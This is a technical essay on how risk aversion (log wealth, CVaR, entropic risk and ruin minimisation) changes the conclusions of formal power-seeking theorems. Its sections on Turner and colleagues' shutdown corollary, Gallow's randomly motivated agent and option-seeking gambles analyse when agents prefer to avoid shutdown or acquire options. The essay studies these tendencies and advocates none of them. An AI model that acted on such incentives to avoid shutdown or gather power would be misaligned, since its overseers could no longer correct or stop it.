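Eden and colleagues prove that two other options do not raise the long-run growth rate for agents with power utilities: a perfect forecast of how often each outcome will occur, and a one-time division of wealth among separate funds. Suppose the log agent must use one stake throughout but learns in advance the share q of rounds it will win. This forecast raises its log wealth after N rounds by about N · (q − 0.6)²/0.48. The variance of q is 0.24/N, so the average total gain is about 0.5, whether there are 100 rounds or 10,000. The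 second bet, by contrast, adds 0.0193 in every round.

William Ziemba, a finance scholar who has advised investors on the Kelly criterion, conceded most of Paul Samuelson's points. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with an average gain of 14% on the stake. In 1,000 trials, each starting with wealth of 1,000, the Kelly strategy produced a median final wealth of 17,269. It finished with more than 100,000 in 166 trials and with only 18 in the worst trial. Staking half as much raised the worst result to 145 but cut the median to 8,043.

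Supporters of ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, reply that the logarithm follows from how wealth changes, not from the agent's tastes. A process is ergodic when the average over many parallel copies equals the average over time for a single copy. Repeated bets with reinvestment are not ergodic, so the expected value describes the average across many gamblers, not what happens to any one of them over time. *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics* (Peters, 2019) argues that recognising this difference resolves many puzzles in economics. An earlier Peters paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, shows that when gains multiply, expected log utility is mathematically the same as growth over time. Where gains add up instead, supporters say the agent should maximise expected money, as Kelly said of the man with a dollar a week.

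People seem to adjust in roughly this way. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects' choices fitted an approximately linear utility when gambles changed their wealth by fixed amounts, and an approximately logarithmic one when gambles multiplied it.

The reply explains why a growth maximiser uses logarithms, but it does not refute Samuelson. The square-root agent can know exactly how its wealth changes and still care about the rare runs that end in a fortune. Kelly had already granted that the right stake in a game that stops after N bets depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. The 86% figure therefore applies to an agent whose goal is growth, whether or not it should have that goal.

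### What learning agents do with multiplying rewards

Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually maximise expected return, so they can be expected to bet too much when gains and losses compound. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a coin toss that wins 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. The agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but the long-run growth rate is highest at a stake of 25%.

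They trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 100,000 episodes and ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. They repeated this with the change in log wealth as the reward, and again with a transformation that the program estimated from data.

| Reward used in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
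| Change in a learned transformation of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The standard agent's mean was low even though it was trained to maximise expected wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included a few enormous wins. The log-trained agent did far better in a typical run but still fell well short of the ideal, a constant stake of 25%, which gives a median of about 50,000.

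They also tried the exponential transformation behind entropic risk. With the risk-averse form, the agent consistently learned to stake nothing. Constant absolute risk aversion helps explain this, because it makes the optimal stake a fixed sum, ln(1.25)/(0.9β), regardless of the agent's wealth. With β = 1, that is about 0.25 out of a starting wealth of 100, which is close to not betting.

Averaging reward over time does not fix the problem if the algorithm takes the expectation first. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in a later overview, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, that an average-reward agent would still stake everything on the coin toss. Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown use the average-reward objective, so they do not describe a growth maximiser in such an environment.

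The overview covers two other remedies. One, from *Beyond expected value* (2025), adds an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective. The other makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that its gains and losses compound. Agents trained either way did better on the coin toss than the standard agent. Researchers have so far tried all these methods only in fairly simple environments. The coin-toss experiments show that training can produce an agent that protects its long-run growth, but they offered a single bet, so they do not test whether such an agent would pay for a second one.

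## Minimising the chance of ruin

A log-wealth agent avoids ruin as a side effect of pursuing growth. For a ruin minimiser, avoiding ruin is the whole objective.

### A penalty on one state

Suppose ruin is a state that the agent can never leave, with a reward of −1, and every other state has a reward of 0. The agent's long-run average reward is then −1 if it ever enters ruin and 0 if it never does, so its expected average reward is minus the probability of ruin. A ruin minimiser is therefore a risk-neutral agent with an unusual reward function. The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to it as published, without the stronger condition on trajectories that CVaR and entropic risk required.

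Corollary 6.14, the shutdown result, holds for this agent by the narrowest possible margin. In the eight-state environment, the orbit has eight members, one for each state that could carry the penalty. If the terminal state carries it, staying out is strictly better. If any other state carries it, the agent can avoid the penalty either by shutting down or by settling in a different state, so it is indifferent between the two. In larger environments, exactly one member of the orbit still strictly favours staying out of the terminal state, as long as the agent can reach at least two other states where it can stay forever.

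By comparison, if one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, staying out is strictly better in four cases and shutdown in one. More places to stay would increase the four, but they would not add to the single case under a penalty. The pull grows only if more states count as bad:

| States with a penalty | Staying out better | Shutdown better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
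| 3 | 21 | 1 | 34 |

Most of these reward functions do not describe ruin in the usual sense, since an agent can leave a state such as R1. The agent avoids the terminal state only because that state is defined as ruin. For example, a firm that defined ruin as a takeover by a rival would have no reason to avoid closing down.

The objective also gives no guidance when ruin is certain under every policy. In a finite environment where every policy always leaves some chance of ruin, ruin is eventually certain, so all policies tie. This happens in the version of Pac-Man with random ghosts. Discounting breaks the tie by making later ruin less bad, but it also changes the objective. At γ = 0.9, certain ruin after 20 steps counts as 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, so the agent prefers it to a 20% chance of ruin now.

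### What extra wealth is worth

Suppose an agent must bet one unit in every round, at even money, and wins 60% of the time. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, gives the chance of ever going broke from wealth i as (q/p)^i, where p is the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. Here that is (2/3)^i. To see why, consider the expected value of (2/3)^wealth after one more bet:

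0.6 · (2/3)^(i+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(i−1) = (2/3)^i.

Betting leaves this quantity unchanged on average. In the long run, wealth either hits 0, where the quantity is 1, or grows without limit, in which case the quantity approaches 0. Its starting value therefore equals the probability of ruin.

| Wealth | Chance of ever going broke | Reduction from one more unit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 22.2 |
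| 5 | 13.2% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.01 |

More wealth always lowers the risk of ruin, but each extra unit removes only a third of the risk that remains. By wealth 20, the risk is close to zero.

If someone offers this agent a one-off gamble before its usual bets, it will choose the option with the lowest expected value of (2/3)^wealth. It therefore behaves like an agent with a constant absolute risk aversion of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. At any level of wealth, it values a coin toss for 20 units or nothing the same as a certain 1.7 units.

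*The surplus process as a fair game* proves a more general link between ruin and utility. Suppose wealth is a fair game in terms of some utility function, meaning that expected utility never changes. Under mild conditions, the chance of ruin is then below one if and only if that function has an upper bound. In the 60% game the function is 1 − (2/3)^wealth, which never exceeds 1. In a 50% game the function is wealth itself, which has no upper bound, so an agent that must keep betting eventually goes broke however rich it starts.

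The agent's chance of ruin depends on the size of its stake as well as its wealth. From wealth 10, two-unit bets raise the chance of ruin to (2/3)^5, or 13.2%, while half-unit bets lower it to (2/3)^20, or 0.03%. Halving the stake reduces the chance of ruin as much as doubling the agent's wealth would, so this agent benefits from the option to bet less but gains nothing from the option to bet more.

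All these figures assume that the agent knows the odds. Suppose one machine wins 60% of the time and another wins 40%, and the agent can't tell them apart. Starting with wealth 10, always playing the left-hand machine gives a 1.7% chance of ruin if it is the better one and certain ruin if it is not. Always playing the right-hand machine gives the opposite results. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) proves that in such problems no policy has the lowest chance of ruin under all possible odds. It instead looks for policies that no other policy can improve on under some odds without doing worse under others. Its lower bound on the chance of ruin is the product of the chances of ruin from playing each machine alone with part of the budget. With 10 units split evenly between the two machines, that product is (2/3)^5 · 1, or about 13%.

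### A safe exit

So far the agent has had to keep betting. *Betting Systems in Favorable Games* (Truelove, 1970) imposes such a requirement through either a $1 fee per play or a $1 minimum bet, so that the gambler "cannot stand pat". Without it, a gambler who wants only to avoid ruin could stop betting.

Suppose the agent in the 60% game has 10 units and gets one chance to leave the casino for good. Outside, it has no more bets or other choices to make, and it cannot go broke. Staying carries a 1.7% chance of ruin, so the agent leaves, and it would pay 9 of its 10 units to do so. The exit has the same structure as shutdown in the eight-state environment, but here the penalty is for staying rather than for leaving.

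The result depends on the offer being final. If the exit stays open, the agent can keep betting until it is down to its last unit and then leave, which is just as safe as leaving now. If leaving carries its own 1% risk of ruin, waiting is strictly better, so the agent does want to keep its options open. From wealth 10, the chance of ever falling to 1 is (2/3)^9, or 2.6%, so the total risk from waiting is 0.026%, rather than the 1% from leaving immediately.

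### A target and unfavourable bets

Shepp (2009) describes a gambler whom the mafia will kill unless he repays a debt, and who can raise the money only in a casino with unfavourable odds. Suppose he has 50, needs 100, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.4. For this kind of game, Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an exposition of a classic book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, derives the chance of reaching a target a from wealth x with unit bets:

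((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

With larger fixed stakes, the same formula applies with x and a measured in stakes. It gives these chances of going from 50 to 100:

| Stake | 40% chance of winning each bet | 60% chance of winning each bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 in a billion | all but 1.6 in a billion |
| 5 | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.4% |
| 25 | 30.8% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% |

At a 40% win rate, each unit staked loses 0.2 on average. The gambler finishes with either 100 or 0, so his expected final wealth is 100 times his chance of success, P:

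100 · P = 50 − 0.2 · (expected total amount staked).

He should therefore bet as little money in total as he can. If he bets one unit at a time, he plays 250 rounds and loses nearly all of his 50 on average. If he bets all 50 at once, he loses only 10 on average. At a 60% win rate, he gains money on average with each bet, so many small bets are best because they let him bet the most in total.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Starting with more wealth still helps, since bold play succeeds with probability 0.16 from 25 and 0.64 from 75. A house limit on stakes can change the best strategy. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) shows that, with a target of 100, betting as boldly as the rules allow remains optimal under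 a limit of 25 but not necessarily under a limit of 30.

The bold gambler with 50 ends the game in one round. But bold play is not the only optimal strategy. From 60, he can stake 40, or he can stake 10 and plan to risk everything only if he falls to 50. Siegrist shows that both strategies have the same chance of success, and that some equally good strategies take many more rounds. A gambler who cares only about survival is indifferent to how long he plays.

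### Ruin and exponential utility

Most firms are somewhere between a purely favourable and a purely unfavourable game. They have income they cannot fully control, and they choose how much extra risk to take. Thomas Ferguson conjectured in 1965 that minimising the chance of ruin in such cases is closely related to maximising the expected exponential utility of final wealth. Browne proved an exact version under particular assumptions in *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process* (1995).

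In Browne's model, the firm's cash flow follows Brownian motion, a continuous random process with a constant average drift. The firm can invest in one stock, whose price is lognormal and not perfectly correlated with the cash flow. No investment strategy can remove the risk of bankruptcy. If there is no risk-free interest, the strategy that minimises the chance of ruin also maximises expected exponential utility at any fixed future date. This strategy keeps a constant amount of money in the stock, regardless of the firm's wealth.

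An example with round numbers, not taken from Browne, shows how this works. Suppose the cash flow averages m per year with a standard deviation of 8, and the stock independently returns 10% per year with a standard deviation of 20%. If the firm keeps an amount A in the stock, borrowing without interest if necessary, its chance of ruin from a reserve of s is exp(−θs), where

θ = 2 · (m + 0.1·A) / (64 + 0.04·A²).

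The numerator is twice the average yearly gain and the denominator is its variance. The best A makes θ as large as possible.

| Average yearly cash flow | Best amount in stock | θ | Chance of ruin from a reserve of 20 | Chance without the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.125 | 8% | 15% |
| 0 | 40 | 0.063 | 29% | 100% |
| −3 | 80 | 0.031 | 54% | 100% |

Risky investment lowers even the profitable firm's chance of ruin. The first units of stock raise its average gain but add little variance, because the added variance grows with the square of the amount invested, A. *Ruin Probabilities and Investment* studies the same question for an insurer that could otherwise keep its funds in bonds.

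With no interest, an agent that maximises expected exponential utility with risk aversion β puts 0.1/(0.04·β) in this stock. Setting β equal to θ gives 20, 40 and 80, as in the table. The equivalence therefore holds at only one value of β for each firm, and that value depends on the firm's circumstances rather than its tastes. The firm that loses money acts as if it were a quarter as risk-averse as the profitable one, which is a milder form of bold play. The equivalence does not extend the entropic orbit counts to ruin minimisers, because both agents in Browne's result already want more money.

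Browne also proved that the conjecture is false when the risk-free interest rate is positive. With interest, a larger reserve earns more safe income, so a ruin minimiser needs less from the stock. At 4% interest, the profitable firm in the example would hold about 11.6 in stock with a reserve of 20, but only 6.7 with a reserve of 100. An exponential-utility agent does not adjust to its reserve this way. In a related model, *An optimal investment strategy with maximal risk aversion and its ruin probability* (Fernández, Hernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2008) finds that the amount such an agent invests depends on the time left until the final date but not on its wealth.

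The assumption of a smooth cash flow matters too, because real insurance claims arrive in sudden jumps. Emms and Haberman (2005) review the case with jumps in *Asymptotic and numerical analysis of the optimal investment strategy for an insurer*. An insurer with no reserve should hold no stock, since any price movement could ruin it at once. As the reserve grows, the best amount of stock approaches a constant if very large claims are rare enough, but grows without limit if claim sizes have a heavy tail. An exponential-utility agent with the right level of risk aversion would invest the same constant amount at zero interest. For insurers with jump claims, the link between minimising ruin and exponential utility therefore holds only approximately, for large reserves and without heavy-tailed claims.

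## When having more options lowers risk, and when it does not

The best of several draws often varies less than a single draw. Risk aversion may therefore give agents an additional reason to prefer states with many options, which would strengthen the tendency that the power-seeking theorems describe. Whether it does depends on how the values of the options vary and on who is uncertain about them.

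### The best of several draws

Suppose a state offers n options, each with a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the best. The best value is below x only if all n values are, which has probability x^n. The best value therefore has mean n/(n + 1) and variance n/((n + 1)²(n + 2)), which falls as n grows.

Now suppose the values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit. The best of n options then has a mean of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and a variance of 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n², so both rise with n.

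| | One option | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: mean | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Uniform: variance | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 | 3/80 ≈ 0.038 |
| Uniform: CVaR, worst 10% | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.348 |
| Exponential: mean | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.833 |
| Exponential: variance | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.361 |
| Exponential: CVaR, worst 10% | 0.052 | 0.241 | 0.437 |

Uniform values cannot exceed 1, so with extra draws the best value tends to be closer to 1 and varies less. Exponential values have no upper limit, so extra draws also make very high values more likely.

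Extra options remain attractive despite the higher variance. If a single draw is at most x with probability F(x), the best of n independent draws is at most x with probability F(x)^n, which is never larger. Having more options therefore never raises the chance of falling below any threshold, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. It follows that adding options never worsens CVaR, entropic risk or expected log wealth, or the chance of ruin if ruin means falling below a fixed level.

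An agent that scores gambles by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean can refuse a second option that could never leave it with less. If the multiple is 3, one draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1 scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the better of two independent draws scores 1.5 − 3.75 = −2.25, so the agent prefers the single draw.

### What a cautious agent would pay

CVaR and entropic risk are both in units of reward, so the rise in an agent's score from an extra option is the sure amount it would give up to have that option. With uniform values, a second option is worth 0.167 to a risk-neutral agent and 0.161 to a cautious agent that maximises CVaR at 10%. Two extra options are together worth 0.25 to the risk-neutral agent and 0.30 to the cautious one. In proportional terms, even one extra option helps the cautious agent far more, because its score quadruples while the risk-neutral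 agent's rises by a third.

The level of CVaR matters too. For uniform values, the CVaR of the best of n at level α is (n/(n + 1)) · α^(1/n), so the second option is worth

(2/3) · √α − α/2.

This gain exceeds the risk-neutral 0.167 for every α between 1/9 and 1, and peaks at 0.222 when α = 4/9. It shrinks to 0 as α approaches 0, because an agent concerned only with the worst case must allow for both draws being near 0. Entropic risk gives a similar pattern, with the second option adding 0.190 at β = 5 but only 0.064 at β = 50.

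When the options' values are exponentially distributed, the second option is worth ln(1 + β/2)/β to an entropic agent. This falls as β rises, from 0.5 for a nearly risk-neutral agent to 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 5. A CVaR maximiser at the 10% level values it at 0.19. In this case, risk aversion always lowers the value of the second option, but never to zero.

### Whose uncertainty it is

The agent in the original theorems does not face these draws, because it knows its rewards and therefore knows which option is best and what it will receive. Turner and colleagues use the distribution over reward functions to represent an observer's beliefs about the agent's goals. Similarly, the random utility functions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants.

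The fall in variance from 1/12 to 1/18 lets an observer predict more accurately how well the agent will do. It doesn't give the agent a safer choice, because the agent already faced no risk in a deterministic environment.

An agent faces the draws itself if it does not yet know what it will want. The economist David Kreps modelled this case in 1979. The agent first chooses a menu, such as a restaurant for next week, then learns its tastes and picks an item. If taste s has probability p(s), the menu is worth

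Σ p(s) · (the highest utility of any item on the menu under taste s), summed over all tastes s.

Adding an item to a menu never makes the menu less valuable, and makes it strictly more valuable if the agent might turn out to like that item best. If the agent's future enjoyment of each item is an independent uniform draw, the figures for the best of several draws describe the risk the agent itself faces.

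How much a second dish helps depends on how its value is correlated with the first dish's. Suppose one dish will be worth U and the other 1 − U, where U is uniform between 0 and 1, so one is good when the other is bad. The better dish is then always worth at least 1/2. Adding the second dish raises the mean by 0.25 and the CVaR at 10% by 0.475, and this CVaR gain is nearly three times as large as when the values are independent. If the two dishes always have the same value, the second adds nothing.

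Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's model to agents that prefer commitment in some situations, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant that serves no dessert. A CVaR maximiser that cannot commit to a plan may also want fewer options, but the cause is a change in how it assesses risk rather than in its tastes.

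### Options for bad times and options on gains

When the agent knows its goals but the world is uncertain, the value of an extra option depends on when the agent would use it. Consider a farm that earns 10 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, each with probability 1/2. A well would let it earn 4 in a bad year. A lorry would let it sell more in a good year and earn 14. The farmer must pay for either one before knowing what kind of year it will be. The highest acceptable prices are:

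| Objective | Well (bad years) | Lorry (good years) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Log wealth, with savings of 10 | 2.54 | 1.22 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 2.76 | 0.93 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 3.92 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The well acts as insurance, lowering the standard deviation of income from 5 to 3, while the lorry raises it to 7. A more risk-averse farmer therefore values the well more and the lorry less. At β = 0.1, the entropic farmer values a small extra amount in a bad year e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the same amount in a good year. If the well or the lorry were free, no farmer who prefers more income to less would be worse off for having it.

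A farmer who wants only to avoid ruin may value either the well or the lorry, depending on the farm's debt. If the farm has no savings and owes 3, the well cuts the chance of ruin from 50% to 0 and the lorry makes no difference. If it owes 12 instead, the lorry cuts the chance of ruin from 100% to 50% and the well makes no difference.

In the counting theorems, the same option can be insurance under one reward function and a chance of a gain under another. Suppose a fair coin leads to outcome G on heads and outcome B on tails, and an extra option lets the agent exchange B for outcome C. The three outcomes have returns of 0, m and 10 in some order, with m between 0 and 10. The extra option helps only when C is worth more than B, which happens in three of the six orders:

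| G | B | C | Rise in expected return | Rise in CVaR, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | m | m/2 | m |
| m | 0 | 10 | 5 | m |
| 0 | m | 10 | (10 − m)/2 | 0 |

Summed over all six orders, the option raises expected return by 10 and CVaR by 2m. On average, a CVaR maximiser therefore values the option more than a risk-neutral agent does if m is above 5, and less if m is below 5. But the option helps the CVaR maximiser in only two orders, compared with three for the risk-neutral agent. If m is 8, for example, risk aversion makes the option useful in fewer orders but raises its average value from 1.67 to 2.67.

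### Waiting for information

Environmental economists have studied the related question of when a society should keep an irreversible choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

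For example, suppose developing a piece of wilderness now brings a gain of 1 this year, then either a gain of 5 or a loss of 5 with equal probability. The expected total is 1. A society that waits will learn whether to expect the gain or the loss and develop only if it expects the gain, so waiting is worth 2.5 on average. Without the chance to learn, waiting would be worth 0, and immediate development would be better.

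There are two ways to measure the advantage of waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning given preservation, which is 2.5 in this example. Another common measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, is the net value of preservation with learning, which is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

Risk aversion can raise or lower the value of keeping a choice open, depending on the alternative. Developing now gives a total of 6 or −4, and waiting gives 5 or 0. Waiting is better by 1.5 for a risk-neutral society, and by 4 for one that maximises CVaR at the 50% level, which gives more weight to avoiding the loss. If the alternative is instead a permanent ban on development, which always gives 0, waiting is worth 2.5 to the risk-neutral society. It is worth nothing to the CVaR maximiser, because it adds only a chance of a gain,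 which CVaR at this level ignores.

### When the promise of information makes an agent less careful

Early decisions can also affect later welfare directly. In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general test for whether the prospect of better information changes such a decision. Gollier, Jullien and Treich applied it in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000) to a product that may turn out to be toxic, where early consumption adds to later damage. Consuming less now is one way to keep options open, because it leaves more room to adjust.

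The answer depends on the utility function v, through its absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and its absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly an agent saves in response to future risk. When the risk is small or has only two possible sizes, Gollier and colleagues prove that better information reduces early consumption at every level of wealth if and only if P is at least 2A. For a power utility, this means relative risk aversion must be no more than 1, the value for log utility.

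The algebra shows why more cautious agents can respond the other way. Let c be early consumption, of which a share δ remains harmful, and let h be the agent's other wealth. Later wealth is h − δc + zC, where C is total exposure to the product and z is the uncertain net benefit per unit. The agent chooses C after learning something about z. For the first two utility functions, it helps to write C as k · (h − δc):

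- Square-root utility is √(h − δc) · √(1 + kz). Better information about z helps the agent choose k, which raises the average of the second factor. This makes the wealth in the first factor more valuable, so the agent consumes less early on.
- Log utility is ln(h − δc) + ln(1 + kz). Information affects only the second term, so early consumption does not change.
- Exponential utility is −exp(−β(h − δc)) · exp(−βzC). Better information lowers the average of the last factor, which makes the harm from early consumption less costly. The agent consumes more early on.

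Gollier and colleagues call the pressure towards restraint a precautionary effect. A wealth effect works against it, because an agent that expects to make better decisions later has less reason to be cautious now. All three examples belong to the family of utility functions where 1/A is linear in wealth. Outside that family, either effect can be larger, depending on the risk.

In this model, the agent adds the utilities of the two periods. An entropic agent that evaluates its total return behaves differently. If early consumption brings a reward r(c), the exponential of the total return is the product of one factor containing r(c) − δc and another containing zC. The agent therefore chooses c to maximise r(c) − δc, whatever it expects to learn.

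All of this assumes that the agent can reverse its early consumption. Gollier and colleagues then add the constraint that later consumption cannot be negative, so the agent cannot remove the toxic product faster than it decays. This gives the agent a separate reason to consume less early, because it may receive bad news when it can no longer reduce its exposure enough. In their simulation with a square-root utility, moving from no information to the most informative signal cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With a log utility, early consumption fell only once the constraint began to matter. With relative risk aversion of 2, the two effects opposed each other, and more information sometimes reduced early consumption and sometimes increased it.

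### An investment that can wait

Owners of real options, which are rights to make an investment later, face the same tension. Suppose a firm can invest now for a sure net gain of 4, or wait a year. In a calm market, investing next year would bring a net gain of 8 or 4, with equal probability. In a volatile market, it would bring a gain of 14 or a loss of 2, but the firm can avoid the loss by not investing.

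| Owner | Invest now | Wait, calm market | Wait, volatile market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 4 | 5.13 | 1.38 |

For the risk-neutral owner, volatility makes waiting more attractive because the option lets it avoid the loss. The entropic owner waits in the calm market but invests at once in the volatile one, giving up its flexibility for a certain gain. Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang found in 2007 that higher volatility can speed up investment in this way when an entrepreneur cannot diversify away the risk, has a strong enough motive for precautionary saving, and would receive the payoff as a lump sum.

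### Random goals and choices that leave less to chance

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can still expect it to favour certain choices. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires the observer treats as randomly sampled. The value Sia gives each possible world is drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, with the same mean for every world. A world includes Sia's own choice, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

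Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but with three or more acts, she can be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow proves that if the values are normally distributed, Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. Gallow measures this by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds an act might lead to. It is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss.

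Suppose Sia can choose sure outcome X, sure outcome Y, or a fair toss between two other outcomes. The toss's expected utility is an average of two random values, so it tends to be closer to the middle and is less often the highest. If the values are normally distributed, Sia picks the toss with probability 30.4% and each sure outcome with probability 34.8%. This bias comes entirely from the observer's uncertainty about Sia's desires, not from risk aversion, because Sia maximises expected utility.

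Risk aversion makes the bias much stronger. A CVaR maximiser at the 50% level judges the toss by its worse outcome, so it picks the toss only if both of the toss's outcomes are better than X and Y. Each of the six pairs of outcomes is equally likely to be the top two, so this has probability 1/6. If X is the only alternative, the agent picks the toss only if X is the worst of the three outcomes, which has probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. Gallow proves that an expected-utility maximiser with n available acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing each one. With three acts this bound is 1/4, so it fails for the CVaR maximiser, which chooses the toss with probability 1/6.

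Gallow also finds a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and Sia predicts its own later choices correctly, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, which has probability 1/10. The outcomes of Sia's choices don't depend on chance in this example, so risk aversion makes no difference.

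The two biases can conflict when the extra options are gambles. Suppose Sia can take a sure outcome or go to a state where it chooses between two fair tosses, with four separate outcomes in total. If values are normally distributed, an expected-utility maximiser goes for the tosses with probability 63%. A CVaR maximiser at the 50% level values each toss at its worse outcome, so a toss beats the sure outcome only if the sure outcome is the worst of the three, which has probability 1/3. Both tosses beat it only if it is the worst of all five, which has probability 1/5. The agent therefore goes for the tosses with probability 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/5 = 7/15, or 47%. Risk aversion thus makes the sure outcome the more likely choice when there are two tosses, but adding a third raises the probability of going for the tosses to 54%.

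A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow describes a version of Russian roulette in which an agent, Sia, can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger and face the same choice again if it survives. Each pull has a 1/6 chance of killing it. More plans begin with a pull than with the safe option, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start and its desires are normally distributed, it is much more likely to pull, all else being equal. Death has no special disadvantage because its value is as random as that of any other outcome.

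A sufficiently cautious agent does not follow this pattern. Suppose Sia maximises CVaR at a level of 1/6 or less and considers death on the first pull worse than the safe option. Every plan that begins with a pull has a 1/6 chance of that death, so its CVaR is no better than the value Sia gives to that death, and Sia takes the safe option. If Sia's desires are chosen at random, this happens with probability at least 1/2, no matter how many further choices Sia would have after surviving.

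## When options can only be gained by taking a risk

In Gallow's Russian roulette, the agent can keep playing only by risking death. Many other ways of gaining options are also risky. The agent gains the options only if its attempt succeeds, and failure may leave it worse off than if it had never tried.

### A gamble for more options

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure outcome z and a gamble. With probability 0.1, the gamble gives outcome d. Otherwise, the agent chooses between two more outcomes, e and f. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four outcomes.

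Every objective favours the gamble in the six arrangements where z has utility 0, and favours z in the six where z has utility 3. The next table gives the gamble's score in the other 12 arrangements. Each row covers two of them, because swapping e and f doesn't change the score.

| z | d | Better of e and f | Expected utility | Entropic, β = 1 | Entropic, β = 3 | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
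| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.93 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.84 | 2.64 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.93 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1 |
| **Gamble better, out of 24** | | | **16** | **14** | **10** | **10** |

The risk-neutral agent takes the gamble in 16 of 24 cases. For the entropic agent, this number falls to 14 at β ≈ 0.93, to 12 at β = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and to 10 at β ≈ 2.29, where the agent chooses the sure outcome in most cases.

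Under CVaR at 10%, extra options cannot restore the majority. If d is the gamble's worse result, it fills the whole worst tenth of cases, so the gamble scores d however good the other outcomes are. The agent therefore gambles only if d is better than z and at least one of the free options is too. But d is better than z in exactly half of all arrangements. With n free options, the share in which the agent gambles is

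1/2 − 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

where the subtracted term covers the arrangements with d best and z second. This share approaches one half as n grows but never reaches it.

A similar limit applies to entropic risk. Since E[exp(−βX)] is at least 0.1·exp(−βd), the gamble's score is at most d + ln(10)/β. However good the options are, the score can be at most 2.30 above d at β = 1 and 0.77 above d at β = 3. The next table extends the count to more options, with utilities 0, 1, 2, ..., n + 1.

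| Free options after the gamble | Expected utility | Entropic, β = 1 | Entropic, β = 3, or CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 45% |
| 10 | 89% | 63% | 49.2% |
| 100 | 94% | 52% | 49.99% |

At β = 3, the lift of 0.77 is smaller than the gap between neighbouring utilities, so d must again be better than z, and the counts match those for CVaR. At β = 1, the agent accepts d even when it is ranked up to two places below z, but this tolerance matters less as the list of outcomes gets longer.

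The result for CVaR holds only if its level is no higher than the chance of d. With two free options and a level of 20%, the agent prefers the gamble in 12 arrangements and z in 10, and is indifferent in 2. At a level of 50%, it prefers the gamble in 16 and z in 8, the same counts as for the risk-neutral agent.

### The missing condition

The majority theorems require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. Here the smaller set is a single lottery that gives z for certain. Relabelling can change which outcome this lottery gives, but it still gives that outcome for certain. Every lottery on the gamble's side gives d with probability 0.1, so none of them is a copy of the sure option.

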